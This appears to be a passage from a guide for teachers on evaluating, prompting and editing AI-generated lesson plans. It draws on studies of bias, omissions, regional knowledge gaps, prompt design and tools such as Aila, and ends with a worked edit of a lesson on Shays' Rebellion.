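Lessons that teachers download may be no broader than AI-generated ones. A 2024 study by Stebbins and colleagues, cited by Trust and colleagues, found that civics materials on Teachers Pay Teachers emphasized symbols such as the flag and the Liberty Bell and ignored the experiences of marginalized groups.

Some omissions are faults whatever one's view of civics. ChatGPT wrote a lesson for a standard on civil rights for "Race, Gender, and Disability" that left out the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 and every landmark Supreme Court case on these rights. Plans on the rights of citizens left out how Black Americans gained citizenship in 1868 and Native Americans in 1924. Lists of omissions also need fact-checking. Trust and colleagues include in theirs that women gained citizenship through the Cable Act of 1922, but that law let most American women who married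 foreigners keep the citizenship they already had.

Whether other gaps matter depends on the purpose of the lesson. In ChatGPT's plan on the Declaration of Independence, students read excerpts from the Declaration and from Thomas Paine's *Common Sense*. The researchers would have liked the plan to include women such as Abigail Adams and Mercy Otis Warren, and the Black poet Phillis Wheatley. If the lesson is about how Paine persuaded his readers, the two texts may be enough. If it is about what liberty meant in 1776, students also need to read someone who had lived without it, such as Wheatley, who had been enslaved.

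A teacher can use the same reasoning on any plan. The teacher first lists the groups that the event affected and marks the ones whose words or actions appear in the lesson. For each unmarked group, the teacher then asks whether hearing from it could change a student's answer to the lesson's main question. If it could, naming the group on a slide won't be enough, and it belongs in the main activity.

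### Slant in wording and emphasis

A lesson can include a group and still describe it entirely from someone else's point of view. In his later chapter, Banks quotes a historical marker at Fort Townsend in Washington State. According to the marker, the growth of a nearby town caused the Indians "to become restive", "settlers" formed a home guard, and the Indians "rebelled" when the government began enforcing a treaty. The slant is in the choice of words, so checking the dates wouldn't reveal it. A teacher can test such a passage by rewriting a sentence as the other side might have written it, for example "The Indians defended their land against invaders". If the new version seems loaded, the original probably is too.

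Clark and van Kessel (2024), in *I, for One, Welcome Our New Computer Overlords*, looked for slant in high school lessons from ChatGPT and from early versions of Microsoft's and Google's chatbots, Bing and Bard. They scored each lesson from 1 (absent or inadequate) to 3 (acceptable) on criteria from published research. These are the scores for the first drafts on the Indian Removal Act, the 1830 law that led to the expulsion of Indigenous nations from the American Southeast:

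| What the lesson should do | ChatGPT | Bing | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize Indigenous sovereignty, government or rights | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Treat Indigenous nations as existing today | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Include resistance and survival as well as the tragedy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Present removal as an ongoing problem | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Name specific nations | 3 | 3 | 1 |

All three chatbots got the lowest score on whether their lessons treat Indigenous nations as existing today. This is a factual gap as well as a slant, since the Cherokee Nation, for example, still has its own government. Whether removal is "an ongoing problem" is more a matter of interpretation. Clark and van Kessel based each set of criteria on one main piece of scholarship, a choice they call subjective, so a teacher who disagrees with that scholarship might score the same lessons differently.

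For lessons on Martin Luther King Jr., no first draft got full marks for showing the many other people and organizations in the civil rights movement. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to add more on systemic racism, the revised version no longer mentioned anyone in the movement except King. Teachers who ask for a missing viewpoint should therefore check that the revision keeps the others.

Emphasis can also slant a lesson. In ChatGPT's lesson on climate change, students discussed what individuals and communities could do, such as recycling or eating less meat, but the lesson left out the large role of companies and national governments. Bing did much better on this topic, getting full marks on the first try for a five-day unit that drew on materials from NASA and Stanford University.

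In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues, who worked with educators in Hawai'i, describe AI output that glorified Captain Cook's relationship with the islands and glossed over the harm he caused. *Using Critical Literacy to Combat Artificial Intelligence's Bias in History*, a conference paper from April 2026, found that both AI-generated and traditional materials reinforce myths about Christopher Columbus. In interviews for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), three educators reported "Eurocentric" results and one reported negative stereotypes about Black children. Two of the four then limited AI in their classrooms. Another noticed before class that a tool had failed to produce content about people who weren't white, and kept the activity but added questions about why.

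### Softened facts and false balance

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of slant, covering 500 disputed events from 45 countries and regions. It pairs a factual account of each event with a distorted version that a government or political movement had promoted. Five medium-sized models wrote about the events in 11 formats, and three AI judges compared the results with both accounts. When the requests were neutral, 11% to 32% of answers, depending on the model, failed to match the factual account.

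The models rarely endorsed the distorted version outright. Their most common fault was to soften or leave out the worst facts, such as by describing a famine that a state had caused as "agricultural difficulties". A search may not expose this kind of phrase, because it isn't exactly false. The teacher can underline each phrase that describes harm and check whether the handout makes clear who did what to whom, and how many people suffered. If it doesn't, the wording may be too mild.

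Textbook passages were among the most factual formats. Museum labels, debate arguments, commemorative speeches and social media posts, which teachers often use to make history lessons more active, were the least factual. When asked for a museum label about a 1957 Soviet industrial accident, the model described a dam collapse, but in the real accident a tank of radioactive waste exploded in the Urals. A teacher who wants a mock museum exhibit might do better to request a factual account first, check it, and have students write the labels.

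The percentages don't apply directly to today's best chatbots, because the researchers tested only medium-sized models. No professional historians took part, and 84% of the events came from seven countries. The AI judges agreed with the majority of human raters on 86% of a small sample, so some individual ratings are probably wrong.

Ortu and colleagues also counted it as a fault when a model presented the factual and distorted versions as equally valid. A teacher correcting slant should therefore add missing viewpoints but not false accounts of what happened. Loyalists and revolutionaries disagreed about whether the colonies should break with Britain, and students can learn from hearing both. But the Soviet officials who dismissed reports of radiation were hiding the tank explosion, and their denial shouldn't be taught as a second viewpoint on whether it happened. A good lesson could ask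 why they hid the explosion while making clear that it took place.

The wording of a request can also introduce slant. Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight models the history papers from Poland's high school exit exam. On essay topics where the model was expected to argue against a statement, GPT-5.4 failed to do so 67% of the time. Under the official marking scheme, essays that took the wrong side scored almost the same as the others, averaging 14.68 out of 15 against 14.69. A teacher who asks for a lesson on "how Columbus discovered America" may get a polished lesson with no discussion of whether "discovered" is the right word. Before using the lesson, the teacher can reread the request and look for assumptions in its wording.

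### Regions that models know less about

Some narrow lessons may reflect gaps in a model's knowledge. *Large Language Models' Expert-Level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser et al., 2024) tested seven models on expert-level history questions with four possible answers. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The more advanced models did best on the Americas and worst on Oceania and Sub-Saharan Africa, though the differences between regions were fairly modest.

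*TiEBe* (2025), which tested models on notable events in 22 countries, found larger gaps. Scores for 12 countries were at least 20 percentage points below those for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points. Models tended to do better on countries with larger economies. The pattern persisted in October 2026, when *ListQA* (2026) reported that models of every family and size it tested were weakest on Africa and Asia. They were strong on South America as well as North America and Europe, so the division isn't simply between the West and everywhere else.

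These gaps may come partly from how hard the questions are. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a test of everyday knowledge, notes that its European questions include obscure topics such as French cheeses and forgotten comedians, so a low score for a continent can reflect harder questions as well as weaker knowledge. Other tests have their own limitations, but *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026), which compares five tests of historical skill, also found that performance falls sharply as the questions move from Western to global history and from multiple choice to open answers.

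Recent models' results on the Polish exam are more encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored over 96% overall, while human candidates averaged 44%. Both models did almost equally well on Polish and world history, but the other six scored 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history. Choosing a leading model may largely solve the problem for a well-documented European country. However, Trzoss and colleagues caution that the exam papers and official answers are online and may have been in the models' training text.

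These studies tested answers to questions, so they don't show how much worse a lesson plan would be. A teacher can get some idea by generating lessons on two similar topics, such as independence in the Congo and in the United States, and counting the local people, places and documents each one names. If the Congo lesson has only general statements about colonialism while the American one has named people and quotations, the teacher should start from a source by a historian of the region.

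### When the lesson changes with the school

Teachers often describe their school in a request so that the chatbot can adapt the lesson. Rubel and Goidel generated their 45 probability lessons partly to test how such a description affects the result. They asked ChatGPT-4 for a five-lesson unit for eighth graders "on grade level". One version of the request ended with a sentence about a "successful school" with high state exam scores, where all graduates go on to four-year colleges. Another described a "struggling school" with low scores, where most graduates don't, and the default version had no description. The researchers ran each version three times in separate chats with the memory feature off, producing nine units.

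They then sorted the 368 verbs that told the teacher what to do:

| Teacher's action | Default | "Struggling school" | "Successful school" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining or showing | 58% (69 verbs) | 43% (61) | 47% (51) |
| Eliciting or discussing students' ideas | 34% (40) | 28% (39) | 29% (31) |
| Monitoring, helping or assessing | 5% (6) | 18% (25) | 18% (19) |
| Managing the class | 3% (4) | 4% (5) | 6% (6) |
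| Meeting social and emotional needs | 0% (0) | 8% (11) | 1% (1) |

The default lessons had about 1.7 explaining verbs for every eliciting verb, and both sets of labeled lessons had about 1.6, so by this measure the "struggling" label didn't make the lessons more teacher-centered. Monitoring rose to the same share under both labels, but it took different forms. "Struggling school" lessons had repeated exit tickets (short questions that students answer before leaving), review games, and a final assessment in all three units. Only one "successful school" unit ended with a quiz.

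The mathematics differed more. Two of the three "successful school" units included advanced topics that appeared nowhere else, such as the addition rule for events that can happen together:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

For one roll of a die, let A be an even number and B a number above 3. Each has a probability of 3/6, but 4 and 6 belong to both, so the probability of A or B is 3/6 + 3/6 − 2/6 = 4/6. "Successful school" lessons also had students investigate probability with simulation software and present their findings. The other lessons mostly used technology to display definitions and examples or run review games.

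The "struggling school" lessons contained 11 of the 12 social and emotional verbs, such as "celebrate" and "encourage". Rubel and Goidel object that the chatbot seemed to offer emotional support and demanding mathematics to different kinds of students, but they don't object to encouragement itself.

Three units per version is a very small base. The researchers report a statistically significant difference in the verbs (*p* < 0.001), but the test treats all 368 verbs as independent, although they come from only nine units. One unusually warm unit could account for many of the 11 verbs. If the label had no effect and two of the nine units happened to include advanced topics, the probability that both would be "successful school" units is

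(3/9) × (2/8) = 1/12

That makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Rubel and Goidel also note that "successful" is positive and "struggling" is negative, so the chatbot may have responded to the tone of the request rather than to any assumption about the students.

Some of the differences could be reasonable. A good teacher might well check understanding more often when students have low exam scores. The advanced topics are harder to justify, because all three requests specified grade level. But the addition rule is a high school topic in the Common Core, the standards that many US states use or have adapted, so the "successful" students may have received extra material while the "struggling" ones still got what eighth graders need. Even so, always giving the extra material to the same schools would widen the gap between schools.

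A larger audit supports the concern about income more than the concern about race. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) tested how models explained science and mathematics to Indian and American students with different profiles. Every model adjusted its explanations to family income, and college prestige also had an effect in both countries. Race, caste, gender and type of school made no significant difference in most conditions. But labels can overlap, and models gave simpler explanations to students at historically Black colleges than to those at Ivy League universities, a small difference of 0.28 standard deviations.

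### Running the changed-label check

A teacher can repeat Rubel and Goidel's experiment on a small scale:

1. Write a request that states the topic, the grade and what the students already know.
2. Make two copies that differ only in one sentence about the school.
3. Run each copy three times, in new chats with memory off.
4. Remove the labels and have a colleague rate the tasks without knowing which copy they came from.
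5. Compare the two sets of ratings.

It's important to rate the tasks and leave the tone aside, because a friendlier introduction doesn't change what students learn. Suppose that the request is for five tasks on multiplying fractions, and the colleague counts how many reach the two high-demand levels of the Task Analysis Guide. These results are invented:

| School description | First run | Second run | Third run |
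|---|---|---|---|
| "The school is in a wealthy suburb." | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| "The school is in a low-income neighborhood." | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every result for the suburb is higher than every result for the low-income neighborhood. There are 20 ways to choose the top three of six runs, so if the description made no difference, the suburb's three runs would all rank highest only one time in 20. If the two rows had overlapped, the teacher would need more runs to tell an effect from ordinary variation. The teacher should also decide what to count before starting, because someone who compares ten features will probably find one that differs between the two schools by chance.

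If the results differ, the teacher can ask whether anything in the description justifies the difference. Neighborhood income is no reason to drop the problem about leftover cake, which needs only paper and a pencil. A better request would replace the school's reputation with a fact about the class, such as "Most students can multiply fractions but can't draw why the method works". That fact would justify including more drawing at any school.

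## Getting better drafts with prompts, examples and specialised tools

A teacher can add a fact about the class to a request in one line. With more effort, they can write a fuller request, attach a rubric, add labeled examples, paste in the school's curriculum, switch to an education-specific tool, or ask for a second draft. The evidence is most encouraging for giving the model good material to work from, and weakest for formulas that only rearrange the words of a request.

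### A fuller request

*An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (Liu, 2025) compared three of the many formulas teachers can find for writing prompts. TAG sets out a task, an audience and a goal, RACE begins by giving the chatbot a role, and COSTAR adds instructions about style and tone. Five chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each used all three to plan a 60-minute high school lesson on the electromagnetic spectrum. The three versions contained almost the same information in different arrangements.

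The prompt formula made little difference to the level of thinking the lessons required. Depending on the formula, 71% to 80% of the learning objectives used verbs from the two lowest levels of Bloom's taxonomy, and none reached "create". However, none of the prompts called for higher-order thinking, only for clear objectives, engaging activities and hands-on demonstrations.

Liu also reports that RACE had the lowest score on a "hallucination index". The name is misleading, because the index counted omissions, such as leaving out Planck's constant, as errors, and Liu found no false statements in any of the 15 plans. The best and worst prompt formulas differed by less than one point per plan, and a teacher who wants Planck's constant in the lesson can ask for it.

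Adding detail to a prompt seems to help more than rearranging it. Liu describes an experiment in which Dornburg and Davin asked ChatGPT for foreign-language lessons with five increasingly specific prompts. The first few prompts sometimes produced plans that lacked basic parts such as checks for understanding. Plans became more complete when the prompt included a rubric or step-by-step instructions, but the activities still didn't become gradually more demanding. The detail has to be specific, since asking for a "highly interactive" lesson hardly changed the level of thinking in the civics plans. Neither experiment compares short and detailed requests on the models of late 2026, which may be better at filling in missing details.

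Teachers can also split the job into several requests. In *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (2025), researchers used either one prompt or three to generate lessons for training new tutors. The single prompt produced objectives that mixed up the tutors in training with the students they would later teach. A classroom teacher can ask for the objective first, correct it, and then ask for the main activity, so a mistake in the objective doesn't affect the whole plan.

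### Attaching a rubric

A teacher can attach the Task Analysis Guide to a request, but this helps only if the model can apply it. Fox and colleagues gave eleven AI tools the guide and twelve mathematics tasks, three from each level. The tools matched the experts' level in 82 of 132 classifications, or 62%. They placed tasks in the two middle levels 103 times, when the correct number was 66. They classified every "procedures without connections" task correctly, but were right in only 9 of 33 cases at the top level, "doing mathematics".

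The prompt, however, asked only whether each task was high or low demand. On that question the tools disagreed with the experts just six times, so they were right in 95% of cases. Four of the tasks use nearly the same numbers, which makes the levels easier to compare:

| Task | Experts' level | Tools that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether 4/100 < 4/96 is true | Memorization | 6 of 11 |
| Use cross products to solve 4/96 = *x*/6000 | Procedures without connections | 11 of 11 |
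| 4 of 96 sampled light bulbs are defective. Set up a proportion to find how many of 6,000 are, and check the batch against a 4% limit | Procedures with connections | 6 of 11 |
| The same light bulb problem with no method given, and an explanation of the decision | Doing mathematics | 5 of 11 |

In both light bulb problems, students find that 4/96 × 6,000 = 250 bulbs are defective. That is about 4.2% of the batch, so the batch fails. The main difference is that one version tells students to set up a proportion.

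Five of the six high–low disagreements concern the first and third tasks in the table, and the tools' ratings were defensible on both. On the first, the experts acknowledged that few students have memorized how 4/100 compares with 4/96. The third task names its method and asks students only to show their work, which is close to the guide's description of procedures without connections. The researchers didn't measure how often experts agree with one another, so some of the tools' errors may be reasonable differences in judgment. The scores could also be too high, because teacher trainers regularly use these tasks and they may have been in the models' training data.

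A tool with a rubric can therefore help to sort tasks into high and low demand, but it distinguishes poorly between neighboring levels. Teachers should also be wary of its explanations, because in the six cases of disagreement, the experts found that the tools relied too much on surface wording, such as the word "procedure".

### Adding labeled examples

Examples can show what the levels described in a rubric look like. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples help with the same twelve tasks, using Gemini and Coteach, which runs on Anthropic's Claude. They first ran the test on October 30, 2025, and repeated it with the same prompt seven weeks later, after Google had replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash. They then ran it again with eight labeled examples, two for each level.

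In one example of a low-demand task, students write proportions to answer questions such as "17 is what percent of 68?" Finding an average score by leveling off stacks that represent the scores is a high-demand task because students can see that an average shares the total equally.

| Tool | October 2025 | Seven weeks later | Seven weeks later, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 7 of 12 (58%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
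| Coteach | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

Gemini's score stayed steady because it misclassified three tasks that it had got right in October but got three others right for the first time. Coteach misclassified four tasks that it had previously got right, and corrected one earlier mistake.

The researchers conclude that improving a prompt is more reliable than waiting for better models, but they tested too few tasks to show this. Each of the 12 tasks counts for about 8 percentage points, so Gemini's whole improvement with examples was one more correct task. Even 7 correct out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 32% to 81% (95% confidence interval).

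Counting only the answers that changed gives a fairer test. Across the two tools, adding examples turned five wrong answers into right ones and one right answer into a wrong one. If examples made no difference and each change were equally likely to go either way, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

2 × (1 + 6)/2⁶ = 14/64 ≈ 0.22

so chance is a plausible explanation. The researchers also changed the file format of the guide when they added the examples, which could have helped by itself. And they report only one run of each test. A chatbot can give different answers to the same request on the same day, so some of the changes over seven weeks may have had nothing to do with updates.

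Earlier research gives stronger reasons to try examples and to expect models to change. Fox and colleagues cite work showing that examples in a prompt usually improve results, with the largest gains from the first one or two. They also cite a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A teacher who relies on a saved prompt can keep a few tasks whose levels are clear and run the prompt on them again after the model is updated.

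These experiments tested how well models sort tasks, so the results may not apply to writing them. Still, providing examples takes a teacher little effort, since most have a question that started a good discussion and another that students answered by copying a sentence. Pasting in both, labelled, shows the model a difference that words such as "rigorous" don't convey.

### Pasting in the school's own curriculum

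In *Scaffolding Middle-School Mathematics Curricula With Large Language Models*, Malik, Abdi and colleagues (2024) interviewed six expert teachers, each with at least ten years' experience, about how they adapt published lessons for their students. They then compared three ways of having a language model write warm-up tasks that refresh what students need to know for a lesson.

The best version gave the model the original curriculum materials and a prompt based on the interviews. Its warm-ups scored significantly higher than those written by expert teachers on fit with the learning objectives, accessibility to students working below grade level, and teachers' preference. This is one of the most favorable results for AI-generated materials, especially given that the models were from 2024. But a warm-up is a small part of a lesson, and the ratings don't measure whether students learned more.

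*COGENT* (2025) found a similar benefit for elementary science readings. Passages written with curriculum guidance averaged 4.62 for curriculum alignment, compared with 4.08 for passages written without that guidance.

Curriculum text in a prompt supplies details that a short request leaves out, such as the vocabulary students have met and the methods they know, but it can also pass on the curriculum's weaknesses. If a textbook chapter contains only exercises, a model that follows it closely may write more exercises. The teacher should therefore also paste in the learning goal and the best task in the unit.

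### How Aila builds a lesson

Some education-specific tools find and insert curriculum text automatically. A well-documented example is Aila, a free lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a public body that provides lessons and other resources to schools in England. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) calls it the UK's first government-funded generative AI tool open to the public. An official record from December 2024, Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, explains how it works:

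1. The teacher enters a subject, age group or lesson title, and Aila creates an empty plan with fixed sections, including prior knowledge, misconceptions and quizzes.
2. Aila searches a database of Oak's roughly 10,000 lessons for ones with a similar meaning, and a second program ranks the results.
3. The teacher can choose one of these lessons as the basis for the new plan, which Oak calls "content anchoring".
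4. Aila sends the language model the teacher's message, the chosen lesson, the current plan and a long set of standing instructions.
5. The model returns changes to particular sections, and the teacher can accept or edit them before moving on.
6. A separate model checks the plan for harmful content and can stop the lesson.

Retrieval-augmented generation finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. It doesn't retrain the model, so a teacher can do much the same thing by hand by pasting a trusted lesson into an ordinary chatbot.

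The standing instructions are harder to copy. By September 2026 they ran to 9,000 words, according to Oak National Academy's *Aila FAQs* (2026). They include good and bad examples for the parts of a lesson. *The pedagogical thinking behind Aila, our AI lesson planning tool* (Clark, 2024) gives a pair for wrong answers in multiple-choice quizzes. When the question asks what the periodic table is, "a table that shows all chemical reactions" is a good wrong answer because a student might believe it, while "an old wooden table" is a bad one because nobody would.

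Writing for Oak, Searle (2024) says in *Understanding the ‘Ai’ in Aila* that these techniques significantly reduce false content and bias, but gives no figures. The best independent evidence on quality is a trial reported in the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, in which materials from teachers with access to Aila were no worse than those from other teachers.

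Oak is open about Aila's limits. Aila draws on the underlying model's general knowledge as well as Oak's checked material, and it has less of that material to use for topics outside Oak's curriculum. In September 2026 it still couldn't make diagrams, and Oak was working to improve it in science, mathematics and modern languages. Every plan also uses Oak's lesson format, so a teacher who uses Aila every day will have to add variety, even if the format is well designed.

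### Asking for a more demanding draft

A teacher who has a weak task can ask the chatbot to improve it. In their second experiment, Fox and colleagues gave the eleven tools six low-demand tasks and the Task Analysis Guide, and asked them to raise each task to "procedures with connections". Two tools couldn't complete some of the requests, which left 61 rewritten tasks.

The researchers report a success rate of 64%, though the full results in their appendix show 38 successes out of 61, or 62%. Fourteen tasks (23%) undershot, staying at a low level. The other nine (15%) overshot and reached "doing mathematics". The researchers count the overshot tasks as failures because a teacher may have good reasons for wanting a more structured task. But those tasks are still demanding, so 47 of the 61 requests (77%) produced a high-demand task.

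The two kinds of failure need different repairs. Coteach's overshot task about garden squares had seven questions, and a teacher could keep the opening prediction and delete most of the rest. An undershot task needs a new idea, as MagicSchool's attempt to upgrade the question about ½ and ¼ shows:

| What MagicSchool told students to do | Why it stayed at a low level | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
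| Convert 3/4 and 2/5 to decimals by long division | It names the method | Shade ½ and then ¼ of a ten-by-ten grid, and read off the decimals |
| Convert the decimals to percents and explain the connection | Students can say that they moved the decimal point | Explain why the same 25 squares show both 0.25 and 25% |
| Draw each fraction and explain how the drawing supports the answer | Students already have the answer | Use the grid to find 3/4 without dividing |

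The repair puts the picture first and restores the original fractions. Under the scoring rules, changing the numbers counted as a failure, but the raters didn't apply this rule consistently. For example, they counted it as a success when ChatGPT turned the cross-products problem into one about a map with a scale of 2 inches to 50 miles.

Such details could move a few tasks from one category to another, and each tool had at most six tasks. Still, the tools seemed to err in opposite directions. All three of ChatGPT's misses were overshoots, and all four of Grok's were undershoots. If a chatbot tends to make tasks too long, the teacher can set a limit of two questions.

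Asking a chatbot to criticize its own draft is less well supported. In *How can we drive up quality standards in AI-generated teaching resources?*, Clark, Dowland and colleagues describe how Oak built an AI judge to rate its quizzes and compared its ratings with those of 20 teachers. Both rated how similar the answer options were, from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding examples of good and bad options raised this to 0.32, which is still low. The typical gap between their ratings (the root mean squared error) fell only from about 2.0 points to 1.7.

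Some products now include a review step. Learning Commons (2026) describes one in Eduaide, a tool for teachers, but the evidence that the step improves materials consists of anecdotes from the companies involved.

Asking a chatbot for specific information about a draft is likely to be more useful than asking whether the draft is good. For example, the teacher can ask for the shortest answer to each question that would earn full marks, along with the sentence in the handout that supports it. If every answer copies a sentence from the handout, the teacher can see that the activity is too easy without relying on the chatbot's opinion.

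### Education-specific tools compared with general-purpose ones

Education-specific tools did slightly better than general-purpose ones in both experiments with eleven tools. They classified 63% of tasks correctly, compared with 61% for general-purpose tools, and put 64% of upgrades at the requested level, compared with 61%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Three of the products run on models from the same companies as general-purpose tools in the experiments, which allows a closer comparison:

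| Tools compared | Tasks classified correctly | Upgrades at the requested level | Upgrades that became high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coteach and Claude | 9 and 6 of 12 | 2 and 4 of 6 | 5 and 5 of 6 |
| SchoolAI and ChatGPT | 7 and 6 of 12 | 5 and 3 of 6 | 6 and 6 of 6 |
| Brisk and Gemini | 8 and 7 of 12 | 2 of 3 and 5 of 6 | 2 of 3 and 5 of 6 |

All three education-specific tools classified more tasks correctly than their counterparts, but they were not consistently better at upgrading tasks. Coteach produced as many high-demand tasks as Claude, and SchoolAI as many as ChatGPT. The products may not run on exactly the same versions as the public chatbots, so the table can't isolate the effect of what each company added.

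The experiments may also not have tested what these tools do best. Stanford EduNLP Lab built Coteach specifically for the Illustrative Mathematics curriculum, whereas Fox and colleagues used separate tasks from teacher training. A school that already teaches that curriculum has more reason to try Coteach than the tool's scores suggest. For other schools, an education label is weak evidence that a tool produces better tasks. It makes more sense to ask which curriculum the tool uses and whether the teacher can see the lesson it draws on.

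A tool that is good at judging tasks is not necessarily good at improving them. DeepSeek classified the most tasks correctly but was only about average at upgrading them. Across all eleven tools, the correlation between the two skills was slightly negative (*r* = −0.35), though with so few tools this may be chance. Teachers choosing a tool should test it on the job they want it to do.

### A complete request

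Here is a fuller version of the civics researchers' twelve-word request, written for one lesson on Shays' Rebellion. It is for a teacher who has found two documents from the period and pasted them below the request.

| Line of the request | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| "Plan one 45-minute lesson on Shays' Rebellion for eighth graders." | A plan that doesn't fit the time or grade |
| "They can name three weaknesses of the Articles but haven't studied the rebellion." | Tasks that repeat known material or assume too much |
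| "By the end, each student should decide whether the legislature should have given the farmers relief, and defend the decision from both documents." | Activities that need only recall |
| "Spend at least 20 minutes on this decision. Don't leave it for homework." | Demanding work that appears only in the extensions |
| "Too easy: 'What taxes did the farmers pay?' Right level: 'Which facts do both writers accept, and where do their explanations differ?'" | Questions that sound analytical but aren't |
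| "Use only the documents below for facts and quotations. Give the paragraph number each time. If they don't answer something, say so." | Invented facts, quotations and sources |
| "List the groups whose views these documents leave out. Don't invent views for them." | Omission and slant |
| "Our last three lessons began with a discussion and had groups summarize a reading. Suggest three other openings." | Repeated lesson structure |
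| "Point out any claim about learning in this request that research doesn't support." | Learning styles and similar myths |
| "First ask me what else you need to know. Then write only the main activity, with the shortest full-mark answer to each question." | Missing details, and faults that spread through a whole plan |

For a mathematics lesson, the line about documents could become "Have students get the answer from a drawing before they calculate, and don't name a method." A limit of one calculation would discourage the long sums that ChatGPT produced when Sapkota and Bondurant asked for demanding tasks.

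This combination of lines is untested, and a long request takes time to write. But the teacher can save it and change only the facts about the class, the goal, the documents and the examples each time. If that is still too much work, the teacher can keep just the goal and the two sample questions for a lesson that needs more thinking. For a lesson that depends on accurate quotations, the documents matter most.

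Even the full request leaves problems. The model may still misquote a document, so someone has to compare each quotation with the original. It can name a group the documents leave out, but it can't make up for a poor choice of documents. It also has only the teacher's description of the students to work from. If half the class can't read eighteenth-century prose, those students won't be able to answer the question about where the writers' explanations differ until someone shortens the texts or explains the difficult words.

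If the teacher opens the lesson by explaining where the two writers disagree, students will mostly be recalling that explanation, whatever the prompt specified.

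## Editing the draft before it is taught

A slide that gives away the answer to the next question is a fault in how two activities fit together, so a teacher finds it only by editing the lesson as a whole. A set order saves work, because some edits make others unnecessary:

1. Fix the learning goal, which determines the tasks worth keeping.
2. Discard or rebuild weak tasks. There's no point in checking the facts in an activity the class won't do.
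3. Check what remains for errors.
4. Add missing perspectives and sources. New documents change how much students have to read, so this comes before any work on reading level or timing.
5. Fit the lesson to the class.
6. Work every problem as a student would. This comes last because any earlier edit can break a question.

The order changes slightly for a mathematics worksheet. The teacher has to solve the tasks early to find their level, and then solve any that they change.

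Carr (2025), in *Evaluation of MagicSchool AI-Generated Elementary Teaching Materials*, summarizes Wiggins and McTighe's "backward design", in which teachers first decide what students should achieve, then what evidence would show it, and only then plan the activities. Many teachers instead start from an activity they like or from the order of the textbook. A chatbot's plan makes that habit easier because it already contains many activities.

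Some evidence suggests that starting from the goal also works for AI drafts. *Shiksha Copilot* (Varuvel Dennison et al., 2025) studied a tool that writes lesson plans from state textbooks for public schools in Karnataka, India. Before the tool wrote a plan, curators with subject knowledge corrected its draft objectives, which were often superficial. For a lesson on the reflection of light, the objectives covered basic definitions but left out image formation and types of mirror. The curators' impression was that plans written from stronger objectives usually needed few later changes, but this was not a measured comparison. The rest of the editing order is based on reasoning alone.

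### A constructed plan for Shays' Rebellion

The draft in this table is a constructed example, not chatbot output. It follows the sequence that Trust and colleagues found in ChatGPT's civics plans and answers their request for a lesson on the Articles of Confederation and Shays' Rebellion. Its objective is "Students will understand the Articles of Confederation and analyze Shays' Rebellion." The teacher has 45 minutes with eighth graders who can already name three weaknesses of the Articles.

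| Draft activity | Level | After editing | Level | Time to edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, 5 min: "What do you know about the Articles?" | Remember | 4 min: A farmer is about to lose his land over a debt. What could Congress do for him under the Articles? | Apply | 2 min |
| Slides, 15 min: weaknesses of the Articles, then the rebellion | Remember | 6 min: the rebellion only, with errors corrected | Remember | 8 min |
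| "Analyze the causes", 15 min: groups answer three questions from a handout | Understand | 15 min: pairs compare a town's petition with the legislature's defense of its policies | Analyze | 18 min |
| Role play, 15 min: a town meeting with assigned parts | Apply | Deleted | – | 1 min |
| Reflection, 5 min: "Write what you learned" | Understand | 5 min: Write the strongest point against your decision and why it didn't change your mind | Evaluate | 2 min |
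| Quiz, 5 min: five multiple-choice questions | Remember | Homework, with one question rewritten | Remember | 4 min |
| Extension: a newspaper editorial for or against the rebellion | Evaluate | 15 min in class: Decide whether the legislature should have given the farmers relief | Evaluate | 4 min |

The editing times are estimates for a teacher who knows the period. The total is 50 minutes, including three for the goal and eight for working through the finished lesson.

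The teacher first replaces the objective with "Each student decides whether the Massachusetts legislature should have given the farmers relief, and defends the decision from two documents." None of the draft's in-class activities would prepare students to do this. The closest activity is the editorial in the extension section, where the more demanding activities in the civics study also tended to be.

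The teacher moves the editorial into class and narrows its question, because a student could condemn the farmers for taking up arms and still think they deserved relief. The teacher cuts the role play because students would only read out positions from cards. This also removes a dozen factual claims on the cards that the teacher would have had to check. The teacher also cuts the slides on the weaknesses of the Articles, because the class already knows those weaknesses.

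The remaining slides contain two errors. One gives "high taxes set by Congress" as the cause of the rebellion. A teacher can catch this without looking anything up, because Congress had no power to tax under the Articles, and Massachusetts set the taxes. Another slide has the US Army defeating the rebels at Springfield in 1786, but the Massachusetts militia turned them back from the arsenal there in January 1787, after Congress had failed to raise enough troops to help. This error matters more than most wrong dates because it hides why the rebellion alarmed people who wanted a stronger national government.

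A quiz question on "a weakness of the Articles" offers both "Congress could not collect taxes" and "There was no national executive" as answers, and both are right. The teacher changes the question to "Which weakness made it hard for Congress to pay for an army?"

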